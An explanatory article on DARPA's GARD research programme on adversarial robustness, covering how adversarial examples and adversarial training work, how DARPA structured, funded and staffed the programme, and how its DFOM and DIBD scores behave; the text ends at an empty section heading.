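# DARPA's GARD programme and public funding of adversarial robustness research

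## Adversarial examples and how DARPA pays for research

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the US Department of Defense that pays for high-risk research. It ran from 2019 to 2024 and paid universities and companies to build machine-learning systems that resist inputs designed to fool them. Researchers had worked on that problem for years before GARD began, and attackers were well ahead of defenders. DARPA chooses a problem, hires several teams to work on it for a few years and then moves its money elsewhere.

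### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers recording the brightness of each pixel and returns a label. Training on labelled pictures adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until most of its labels are correct. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong answer. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the best-known case, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too slight for a person to notice.

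Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced that picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a simple rule. For each pixel, they worked out whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increased the error. The amount, written ε (epsilon), was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

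They explain that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. If an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the total rises by 1 for 1,000 inputs and by 100 for 100,000. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the shifts mostly cancel out.

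Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on the altered ones. The shift was much larger, at 0.25, but people can still read digits altered this much easily. They hypothesised that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, and their main evidence was that such a crude attack worked on several of them.

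### What the attacker knows and can change

The problem is meaningless without some limit on the attacker, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. A defence therefore needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual version for images, in which the altered picture must lie within a distance ε of the original. Most often that means no pixel may change by more than ε. They concede that real attackers don't follow this limit, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

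Attacks also differ in timing. An *evasion attack* (called an "inference attack" in GARD's documents) changes the input to a finished model. A *poisoning attack* tampers with the training data so that the model learns to misbehave. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a weakness that stays hidden until the attacker chooses to use it.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including every weight. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a *transfer* attack, which DARPA also calls a blind attack, the attacker cannot do even that, and builds adversarial examples against a different model in the hope that they will also fool the target, which they often do. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made against one of their networks fooled a differently trained one 40.9% of the time.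 Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, and researchers normally test defences against a white-box attacker.

Most of this work altered digital files. A *physical attack* changes the scene a camera records, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Carlini and colleagues were skeptical of this scenario because few real attackers would make money by crashing cars. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), Musser, Spring and colleagues reported that attacks on AI systems had still mostly taken place in research settings. They expected more attacks, though, and warned that developers cannot patch a model as they patch ordinary software. A repair may require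 retraining the whole model, which costs money and can make it worse at its normal task.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is *adversarial training*: attack the model while it is learning, and train it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and his co-authors had a cheap version in 2014, which cut one network's error on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form. For a training set of *N* pictures it reads:

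$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i;\;\theta)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is one of the pictures, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker changes the picture by δᵢ, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the threat model allows, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. Summing the losses (Σ) and dividing by *N* gives the average over the training set.

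In the inner part of the formula (the max), the attacker picks the permitted change that does the most damage. In the outer part (the min), the trainer picks the parameters that keep the average damage as low as possible. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the pixel-shifting step many times and moves the picture back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

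Against the strongest attacks they tried, their model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept an accuracy of more than 89%. Their model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%. Guessing would score 10%, so this was real progress, but an ordinary network gets about 95% of the same photographs right when nobody is attacking it. The protection also extends only to the changes in 𝒮. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the document that invited proposals for the programme, DARPA called the method promising but noted that it was slow to train and did not stop attacks that measured the size of a change differently.

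### Why the field was pessimistic by 2019

Other defences did worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. Such an attacker works out which way to change each pixel from the gradient, a calculation of how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Seven of the nine defences relied on disrupting this calculation, which a defence can do on purpose or by accident, and left the weakness in place.

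One common design passed each picture through a clean-up filter that didn't allow gradients to be calculated. Athalye's team ran the filter as normal but computed the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. Since a clean-up filter returns nearly the picture it received, this approximation was good enough. With this and two related tricks, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The two defences that did not depend on the effect both used adversarial training, and Mądry's kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to the original claim.

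Athalye's team used an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that other tests are worth little, because existing attacks suit existing defences and may fail against a new one even if it is weak. They also say that inventors easily fool themselves about their defences. An attacker needs only one input that works, so a defender has to show that none exists, which sampling cannot do. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. In February 2019 they wrote that most papers proposing a defence were "quickly shown to be incorrect".

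That month DARPA judged that the field looked "increasingly pessimistic", and it cited theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks might be inevitable. The record was a little better, since Athalye and colleagues had left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. But new defences kept failing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that another had very little robustness.

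### How a DARPA programme works

DARPA was founded in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik alarmed Washington. It has no laboratories of its own. About 100 programme managers direct its spending, which came to $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In fiscal 2020, companies did 62% of the work by value, and universities did 18%, worth $668 million.

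The managers come from universities, companies and government, and stay for three to five years. Their identity badges show the date they must leave (DARPA, 2016, *Innovation at DARPA*). A manager usually arrives with an idea, persuades the agency's leaders to back it, and sets the milestones in advance.

The manager then publishes a *broad agency announcement* (BAA), which describes the programme and invites proposals. DARPA (2023) restricts BAAs to research for which it can expect proposals that differ in approach. An office that wants a specific piece of equipment must use another procedure. Reviewers weigh scientific merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the costs are realistic. The process is quick; for GARD, DARPA briefed prospective bidders on 6 February 2019, published the announcement on 12 February and closed it on 11 April.

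DARPA calls the winners *performers*. It typically has several of them work on the same problem at once and holds them to common targets. It planned GARD as 48 months in three phases, with a main evaluation towards the end of each. It also reserved the right to pay in instalments and to treat later phases as options, so a team that misses its milestones at a "go or no-go" review may not get the next phase. In 2016 Pamela Melroy, then deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said that the agency stops a project by cutting the contract back to the work already done plus a final report.

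### Budget categories and types of award

Pentagon budget documents sort research money by how close the work is to use. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions. Basic research (code 6.1) seeks fundamental knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised need, up to the point of showing that a solution is feasible. Advanced technology development (6.3) builds and tests components and prototypes. Together the three make up the defence science and technology budget, which was $18.9 billion for fiscal 2025, or 13% of all defence research and development money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In fiscal 2021 DARPA spent 15% of its budget on basic research, 39% on applied research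 and 44% on advanced technology development.

DARPA described GARD as basic research and excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems from the programme. This matters to universities because Defence Department policy leaves the results of "fundamental research", basic or applied, as free to publish as possible, and DARPA expected to put no publication restrictions on such work under GARD.

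GARD's announcement allowed four types of award. Under US law, a *procurement contract* buys something for the government's own benefit, and the contractor must deliver what the contract specifies. A *grant* supports work that serves a public purpose, and the agency stays largely out of the way. A *cooperative agreement* is similar to a grant, except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. An *other transaction* is a flexible agreement outside the normal procurement rules, which Congress created to attract firms that avoid government business. The government's contracting officer would choose among them based partly on how much the two sides would need to interact. They would interact often, since every GARD team had to hold a monthly call with the programme manager and send DARPA monthly financial reports and quarterly technical reports.

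Most academics are used to investigator-led grants, in which a professor proposes her own question to a body such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science outside medicine. NSF programme managers generally inherit their programmes, must convene panels of outside scientists, and choose proposals mainly by the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager, by contrast, picks the question and may overrule the reviewers.

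The Congressional Research Service reports a complaint that DARPA loses institutional memory because its managers leave so soon, and that their successors repeat old work. DARPA replies that a long institutional memory preserves outdated judgements about what cannot be done. Adversarial training gives that reply some support because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, it succeeded when researchers carefully revisited ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

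The short horizon also affects university groups. An American doctorate in computer science commonly takes five years or more, so a student who starts on the first day of a four-year programme will probably still be studying when it ends. According to DARPA's *Our Research* page, programmes last three to five years on average, the agency then shifts its resources to other priorities, and the people who ran archived programmes may no longer be available to answer questions.

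## What GARD asked for and whom it paid

DARPA gave itself four years to make progress on a problem that many researchers were growing pessimistic about. In its February 2019 announcement, it set three objectives: a theory of what makes a machine-learning system defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test those defences in realistic scenarios. It would not fund small improvements to existing methods or defences aimed at a single attack.

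Each objective responded to a complaint about the field. Researchers had no general account of why models are vulnerable, which left blind spots for attackers to exploit. Most defences suited only the attacks they were designed to stop. The usual tests reported simple measures that had little to do with security.

Before GARD, most experiments had tested classifiers on altered still images. DARPA listed eleven factors that GARD should consider, and most of them went beyond such tests. The programme would cover sound and video as well as pictures, and attacks using stickers in the street as well as altered files. It would also cover systems that find objects in a scene or predict what happens next, and kinds of machine learning other than deep networks. In published work, researchers often assumed that attackers had unlimited computing power. DARPA thought this unrealistic, so it required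 teams to measure the time and computing power that every algorithm used.

DARPA also wanted defences that adapt as an attack changes, because a fixed defence may stop one attack and miss the next. It suggested biology as a source of ideas, since the immune system, for example, relies on several mechanisms working together. But it warned that resemblance to a living system is no evidence of robustness, and said it would judge such defences only by how well they protected a model.

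### Separate teams to build and to test

DARPA divided the work into two *technical areas* (TAs). It planned several awards in TA1, for developing theory and defences, and one in TA2, for building the software to test them.

The theory work was called TA1.1. In every phase, each theory team had to make progress on at least one of four tasks: devising measures of robustness, identifying what makes a system vulnerable, analysing which situations a defender could withstand, or calculating what a defence costs under a given threat. DARPA expected publishable papers, including at least one per phase on the programme's test scenarios. It encouraged theory teams to use the testbed but didn't require it.

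TA1.2, which DARPA called the heart of the programme, covered working defences. Every team had to defend still images and either sound, video or both. Teams could add one more kind of data, such as infrared, text or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Text, which today's language models process, was therefore optional. Teams could work on evasion, poisoning or both, and had to say which scenarios their methods could handle and where they would fail.

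The TA2 team had to write code for published attacks, add new ones as they appeared, and supply standard defences for comparison. DARPA wanted other organisations to be able to use this software, which became the testbed Armory.

An organisation could submit separate proposals for TA1 and TA2, but a TA1 award made it ineligible for every part of TA2. DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the tests objective. A government evaluator, whom DARPA did not recruit through the announcement, would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations, so the testbed's builder would not choose the tests. The main scores would measure how much of the accuracy lost to an attack was restored by a defence, with targets that rose in each phase.

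This was better than the usual practice, in which the people who invent a defence also test it. Carlini and colleagues warned that same month that inventors easily fool themselves. But GARD was to rely exclusively on published attacks, and DARPA ruled that inventing new ones was out of scope for performers. That is hard to reconcile with another of Carlini's points, that existing attacks may fail against a weak new defence. The TA2 team could adapt a published attack to a scenario, for instance by making it work in the physical world. As written, though, the rules left little room for anyone to study a particular defence and design a new attack to beat it.

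The rule was especially awkward for audio because, according to DARPA, nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defence against one. If a team ran short of published attacks, the government would negotiate changes to the team's work plan.

### From one sensor to several

The first phase was to last 12 months, and the other two 18 months each. DARPA told bidders to assume a start date of 1 December 2019 when estimating costs.

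In phase 1, teams would defend systems that had one sensor, such as a camera or microphone. DARPA complained that much earlier work used image collections too simple to test a defence properly, and told teams to prepare for data on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Teams that chose sound would have to classify noises and work out which of 20 people, all with the same language and accent, was speaking. Teams that chose video would identify and locate objects.

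Phase 2 would add several sensors of the same type, such as two cameras filming one scene, along with backdoors, combinations of attacks, and prediction tasks. In phase 3, teams would have to combine different kinds of sensor, such as video with sound, and could let the system gather more data before it decided. Using several sensors is appealing because a sticker that fools a camera doesn't affect a microphone. DARPA expected attackers to respond by attacking several sensors at once, although nobody had yet published such an attack.

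DARPA also planned to give the attacker more power with each phase, introducing black-box attacks in phase 2 and white-box attacks, the usual academic test, in phase 3. That order gave teams time to develop their methods, but the plan left the hardest test until the last 18 months.

Every phase had to include at least one scenario in the physical world. The other scenarios could use digital files or simulations. Teams would meet for evaluation twice a year, alternately near Washington and in San Francisco. DARPA told them to plan for four days at each main evaluation and three at each less formal one in between.

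### What DARPA excluded

DARPA excluded military data, attacks on military systems and several related subjects. One of these was privacy, including data theft and *model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its training data. These attacks do harm without making the model give a wrong answer, and GARD covered only inputs that cause wrong behaviour.

GARD also excluded general robustness to noise. A model that copes with rain or a grainy picture may still fail against an attacker, who can reliably produce an input that would almost never arise by chance. By Goodfellow's arithmetic, an attacker can choose shifts that add up, whereas random shifts cancel out.

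DARPA also refused methods that only detect attacks. It accepted detection as one part of a defence, because a system that detects an attack can stop accepting input. But detection alone doesn't complete the system's original task. For example, a self-driving car that detects tampering with a road sign must still interpret the sign.

GARD excluded ordinary cybersecurity, even where the system under attack used machine learning. It also excluded the general use of AI in conflicts, including game theory, unless a team could show that a method from those fields helped with GARD's own problem.

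The exclusions limited the programme to a single scientific question. But because they left out military systems, success in GARD would not show that a defence worked on military data. Whoever took over the tools would have to establish that.

### Three programme managers

Hava Siegelmann managed the programme when DARPA published the announcement. Bruce Draper was in charge by May 2022, according to *GARD* (2022), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. In April 2024, as GARD was ending, ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) cited Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, on the programme's aims.

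Turnover like this is normal at DARPA. The manager who launched GARD had left the job before the programme's planned final phase, which DARPA originally scheduled to start in June 2022.

### The budget

DARPA asked Congress to fund GARD as basic research. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of the budget request for fiscal 2020, lists the programme under "Math and Computer Sciences", within the larger Defense Research Sciences budget line. It shows $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and a request of $17.244 million for fiscal 2020. DARPA attributed the increase to further work on defences and the first version of the testbed.

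The entry describes GARD as expanding on problems encountered in Lifelong Learning Machines, an earlier DARPA programme. One sentence refers to GARD as "RAIAD", presumably a working title left in by mistake.

Fiscal 2019 ended on 30 September 2019, two months before the start date DARPA had given bidders. The Pentagon generally has two years to commit research money, so fiscal 2019 funds could still be committed after that year ended.

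GARD was ordinary in size for a DARPA programme. DARPA's 2020 request for it was 4% of the $432.3 million sought for Defense Research Sciences, and about 8% of the part for mathematics and computer science. In the same document, DARPA requested similar amounts for two other new AI programmes: $16.8 million for Machine Common Sense, on everyday reasoning, and $14.5 million for Learning with Less Labels, on training models with less labelled data.

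The Pentagon requested $10 million in fiscal 2024 funding for GARD, which was due to wind down that year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

GARD's total cost is not established. The amounts for fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023, when most of the work took place, are missing. The figures for 2020 and 2024 are budget requests, which can differ from what Congress grants and what an agency spends.

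The three known figures add up to $33.3 million. If each missing year fell between the $10 million of 2024 and the $17.2 million of 2020, the whole programme would have cost roughly $63 million to $85 million. The larger budget line weakly supports this assumption. *Defense Research Sciences*, a page on HigherGov, a commercial site that compiles federal spending data, puts that line at between $404 million and $449 million in every year from 2020 to 2023, so DARPA made no deep cut to it in the missing years. But the line paid for many programmes, and GARD's share could have changed considerably without visibly affecting the total.

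### Who received the money

DARPA did not fix the size of awards in advance. It invited bidders to send a five-page summary within two weeks of the announcement, and told them whether it was interested. A full technical proposal could be up to 25 pages long. Foreign organisations could take part if they complied with security and export rules. Government laboratories could bid only if they showed that private organisations could not do the work.

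Three university awards are well documented, and the federal record for each lists GARD as the award's purpose. They went to the University of Maryland (HigherGov's *HR00112020007*), the University of Southern California (HigherGov's *HR00112020009*) and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (HigherGov's *HR00112020003*), a small graduate school for computer science.

| Recipient | First commitment | Final commitment | Start | End |
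|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | $186,000 | $3,077,884 | 12 December 2019 | 15 May 2024 |
| University of Southern California | $880,000 | $4,859,695 | 30 January 2020 | 16 May 2024 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $174,000 | $3,088,765 | 6 December 2019 | 16 February 2024 |

All three were cooperative agreements with an initial term of 12 months, the length of phase 1. DARPA extended them and added money later.

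The gap between first and final sums matters for a university because a professor who admits a doctoral student on such an award is counting on money that the agency has not yet promised. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS, described a $3.1 million grant for a four-year project, but DARPA first committed $186,000. At the award's average rate of about $58,000 a month, that would have lasted a little over three months. Southern California's first $880,000 would have lasted about nine months at the average rate of its own award.

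Tom Goldstein led the Maryland project. He worked with four colleagues in the computer science department, John Dickerson, Furong Huang, Abhinav Shrivastava and David Jacobs, and with Jonathan Katz of George Mason University. The University of Maryland gives the project's title as "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward" and puts the award at $3.2 million, slightly more than the figure in the federal record.

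The team wanted to develop better practical defences against both evasion and poisoning, to prove mathematically that some of these defences stop certain attacks, and to extend earlier theoretical work by Goldstein and Dickerson on why systems are vulnerable. Its intended targets included software that detects copyright violations and programs that trade on the stock market. Goldstein said that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied the security of machine learning for either.

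The University of Southern California submitted its proposal, "LR2 Learning Robust Representations", on 11 April 2019, the last day DARPA accepted bids. The award began nine and a half months later. The Toyota institute's record has an entry for subgrants, so some of its $3.1 million probably went to other institutions.

Companies also received money. Intel was the prime contractor on a four-year project, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its subcontractor. Jason Martin of Intel was the principal investigator. Georgia Tech called the award "multimillion-dollar" and said the team would concentrate on object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things they find in a picture. Georgia Tech knew of no real-world attack on such a system at the time. Intel's staff demonstrated a possible attack with a T-shirt whose printed pattern confused the software.

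The DOT&E notice also names Two Six Technologies (a defence contractor), IBM, MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the government), the University of Chicago and Google Research. MITRE seems to have done at least part of the evaluator's job, since DARPA (2021) credits it with producing datasets and scenarios for the testbed.

Organisations on that list did not necessarily receive GARD money. In 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that some of the programme's algorithms came from work with "the research teams that we're funding" and with researchers at Google, according to DefenseScoop. His wording suggests that Google's researchers may have been unpaid partners.

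DARPA also funded research on adversarial attacks outside GARD. Soheil Feizi, also at Maryland, led a two-year, $971,000 project with three researchers at Johns Hopkins University. According to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*, he planned to "attack the attacks", whereas most researchers were trying to improve defences. Counting this award as part of GARD would overstate what the programme gave to universities.

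The three documented university awards total $11.0 million, which is 13% to 17% of GARD's total cost if the guess about that cost is roughly right. The rest would have gone to Intel, Georgia Tech, the builders of the testbed, the evaluator and other teams. It is not established how much GARD money, if any, reached Johns Hopkins, the University of Wisconsin, MIT or the research institute SRI.

### How many doctoral students $3.1 million pays for

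Doctoral students do much of the research in a university group, so student-years are a useful measure of an award's size. The figures below are assumptions about a typical American computer science department in the early 2020s and do not come from Maryland's accounts.

Suppose a student receives a stipend of $35,000 a year. Health insurance and other benefits cost $5,000, and computing and travel cost $10,000. The university adds *overhead*, a charge for buildings and administration, which I will not itemise further than to set it at 50% of those costs. It also charges the award $15,000 for tuition, on which universities usually take no overhead. In dollars, one student then costs

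$$(35{,}000 + 5{,}000 + 10{,}000)\times 1.5 + 15{,}000 = 90{,}000 \text{ a year.}$$

Maryland's $3,077,884 would pay for about 34 student-years at that price, or between seven and eight students at any one time over the 53 months of the award. The estimate falls to 30 student-years with a $40,000 stipend and 60% overhead, and rises to 39 with a $30,000 stipend and 40% overhead.

These figures are all too high because they leave no money to pay anyone else. Suppose the award also paid each of the six professors $15,000 for one summer month a year and employed one postdoctoral researcher at $80,000 a year, with benefits included in both amounts. With overhead, that would cost $255,000 a year, or about $1.1 million over 53 months. The remaining $1.95 million would pay for about 22 student-years, or five students at a time among the six professors.

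If a doctorate takes five years, that is enough for four doctorates and part of a fifth, though no student could have started and finished one within the award's 53 months.

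## How GARD scored a defence

DARPA planned to judge the teams mainly by how much accuracy their defences saved under attack. Accuracy alone is a poor score for this, because a system that is 60% accurate under attack may have lost 30 points to a strong attack or 3 points to a feeble one. DARPA therefore defined two ratios, built from four measurements of accuracy on the same task:

- *N*: no attack and no defence
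- *P*: an attack and no defence
- *B*: an attack and a standard, or *baseline*, defence
- *M*: an attack and the team's new defence

The *Defense Figure of Merit* (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. *Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense* (DIBD) is the accuracy the new defence restores divided by the accuracy the standard one restores.

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

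A DFOM of 1 means the defence undid all the damage, and 0 means it did nothing. DARPA's stated ultimate goal was a DIBD above 1, which means the new defence beat the standard one. DARPA thought DIBD was better for comparing results across scenarios, because some scenarios are harder to defend than others and the standard defence would face the same difficulty.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate without an attack (*N* = 90) and an attack cuts that to 10% (*P* = 10). A standard defence raises it to 45% (*B* = 45) and a new one raises it to 60% (*M* = 60). The attack removed 80 points and the new defence restored 50 of them, so its DFOM is 50/80, or 0.625. The standard defence restored 35 points, so the new defence's DIBD is 50/35, or about 1.43.

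DARPA set these targets, with the DFOM before the slash and the DIBD after it:

| Data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The example defence passes phase 1 but fails phase 2 on both ratios. To pass phase 2 with still images, it would have to keep the classifier's accuracy above 66% for the DFOM target and above 80% for the DIBD target. In phase 3, those thresholds rise to 86% and 115%.

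DARPA left some of the rules vague. It wrote of "DFOM and DIBD" targets in one place and "DFOM or DIBD" in another, so it is unclear whether a team had to meet both. It also wanted scores for many random samples of inputs, and said that the target must be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. Taken literally, this means a defence could pass if only a tenth of the samples reached the target, but DARPA may have meant that nine in ten must reach it.

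### Why the last targets needed a weak baseline

No classifier is 115% accurate, so a perfect defence would fail phase 3 in the example. Dividing one ratio by the other shows why:

$$\frac{\text{DFOM}}{\text{DIBD}}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\times\frac{B-P}{M-P}=\frac{B-P}{N-P}$$

The new defence's accuracy, *M*, cancels out. What remains is the baseline's own DFOM, the share of the loss that the standard defence restores.

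A defended system under attack will rarely do better than an undefended system that is not being attacked. If *M* cannot exceed *N*, DFOM cannot exceed 1, and DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. DIBD can then exceed 3 only if the standard defence restores less than a third of the loss, and 100 only if it restores less than 1%. In the example, the standard defence restores 44%, which limits DIBD to about 2.3.

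The sound and video targets therefore make sense only if DARPA expected the standard defences to be almost useless. That was a fair guess in 2019, especially for sound, where nobody had published a defence against a physical attack. But it meant that reaching the target depended as much on the baseline as on the team's work. If somebody had found a simple defence that recovered 5% of the loss and DARPA had adopted it as the baseline, no team could have scored above 20.

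For images, DARPA gave Mądry's adversarial training as an example of a baseline. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) listed 44.71% as the lowest accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model under outsiders' attacks. An ordinary network gets about 95% with no attack and close to 0% under an attack of this kind, so adversarial training restores about 47% of the lost accuracy. Against that baseline, even a defence that restored all of it would have a DIBD of about 2.1, below the phase 3 target of 3.

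Five years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported a record 73.71% on the same task. On GARD's scale that is a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.65, which meets the phase 2 target for DFOM but not for DIBD. The same study found a limit that more computing power would not raise. The researchers showed people the altered pictures that their best model got wrong, and people also got many of them wrong. Some of those pictures no longer show what their labels say, so part of the lost accuracy cannot be recovered. These results are only a rough guide to how hard GARD's targets were, because CIFAR-10 is an academic benchmark and GARD's own tests used different data and attacks.

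The same difficulty arose in GARD's own scenarios. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the Armory testbed, gives results for the standard defences. These were JPEG compression for aerial photographs and ordinary video compression for videos of people performing actions. JPEG compression discards fine detail and may discard the attacker's changes with it. The accuracies in the table below are Armory's, and the last two columns are calculated with the formulas.

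| Task and attack | *N* | *P* | *B* | Baseline's DFOM | Highest possible DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photos, one faint pattern added to every picture | 93% | 6% | 40% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Aerial photos, patch | 93% | 23% | 21% | below 0 | meaningless |
| Video, altered border, 10% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 3% | 0.03 | 31 |
| Video, altered border, 15% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 92 |
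| Video, altered border, 20% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Video, very slight changes to frames | 92% | 0% | 81% | 0.88 | 1.1 |

The phase 3 targets cannot be met in any of these rows. DIBD requires dividing by zero where compression does nothing, and it gives a good new defence a negative score where compression makes matters worse, as with the patches on aerial photos. Compression also made speech recognition worse under one common attack, raising the share of words the software got wrong from 46% to 53%.

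Even where DIBD can be calculated, it can be very unstable. Armory's developers ran the video tests on 100 clips, so the 1% in the fourth row is a single clip. A new defence that reached 46% would have a DIBD of 46, but if compression had worked on two clips instead of one, that DIBD would be 23.

### How a weak attack inflates the score

DARPA warned that a team could game a simpler measure, *N* − *M*, which is the accuracy still missing with the defence in place. A weak attack keeps this gap small whatever the defence does. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88% and a useless defence leaves it at 88%, the gap is two points, which looks like near-perfect protection. The defence's DFOM score is 0, because it restored neither of the two lost points.

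DFOM has no such protection against an attack that ruins the undefended system but is poorly suited to the defended one. *P* is then low and *M* is high, so the ratio looks excellent. In the last row of the table, for example, ordinary video compression scores 0.88 against very slight changes to the frames, well above the phase 2 target. When the attacker made changes almost four times as large, still only 1.5% of the brightness range, accuracy with compression fell from 81% to 23% and the DFOM score fell to 0.25.

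Earlier published defences had also proved weaker than claimed. Brendel and colleagues compared inventors' claims with the best results of outside testers. A defence for handwritten digits, called distillation, had a claimed accuracy of 99.06% under attack, which outsiders cut to 3.6%. They cut the accuracy of logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, from a claimed 27.9% to 0.6%. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model lost just over two points. An attack can fail on a vulnerable model because the tester stopped it too early, chose poor settings or relied on gradients that the defence had scrambled.

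A defence's score also depends on what the attacker knows about it. Armory's 40% for JPEG compression on aerial photos comes from pictures that its developers altered to fool the *undefended* model and then passed to the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best attacks typically succeed less than half the time when transferred from one model to another. A defence that merely changes the model could therefore keep about half the model's accuracy under such a test and pass phase 1, which required a DFOM of only 0.3. JPEG compression scored 0.39, above that target.

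### Cost, time and kinds of error

DARPA said it would weigh the two ratios against several other measures, whose priorities would vary by scenario. Some described the attack, such as how many times the attacker had to query the model or how many training examples he had to poison. Others described the time and computing effort needed to train and run the defence, and the energy it used, which matters for equipment that has to be small and light.

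DARPA gave the example of a defence that beats its accuracy target but needs too much computing power to be practical. Tramèr and colleagues examined some real examples. One of them, ME-Net, deletes many of a picture's pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. One method of reconstruction took about a second per picture, and combining it with adversarial training would have taken about ten years of processor time. Another defence had to classify thousands of noisy copies of each picture before giving an answer.

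DARPA also distinguished three kinds of mistake a defence could make when it tried to detect attacks: false alarms, missed attacks, and failures to recover from a *targeted* attack, which aims to produce a particular wrong answer. DARPA planned to require fewer missed attacks in phase 2 and better resistance to targeted attacks in phase 3.

Accuracy can hide such differences. In one GARD scenario, Armory's developers inserted a hostile patch into simulated street scenes and ran software that detects vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. With small patches, the software still found 54% of the real objects, compared with 57% without an attack, but the number of objects it reported that were not there rose from 0.8 to 7.6 per picture. A defence scored only on the share of real objects found would have had just three percentage points to recover. The test used only ten pictures, so the exact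 figures mean little, but Armory also reports many phantom objects in a later test on twenty pictures, with 22.55 per picture under attack without a defence and 13.70 with JPEG compression.

Neither ratio directly measures how much a defence lowers performance when there is no attack. On satellite images, JPEG compression lowered an object detector's score from 0.284 to 0.232 without any attack. For a system that is rarely attacked, that loss could outweigh the defence's benefit. Armory's tables record the loss, so the evaluators could take it into account.

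### Published attacks and adaptive attacks

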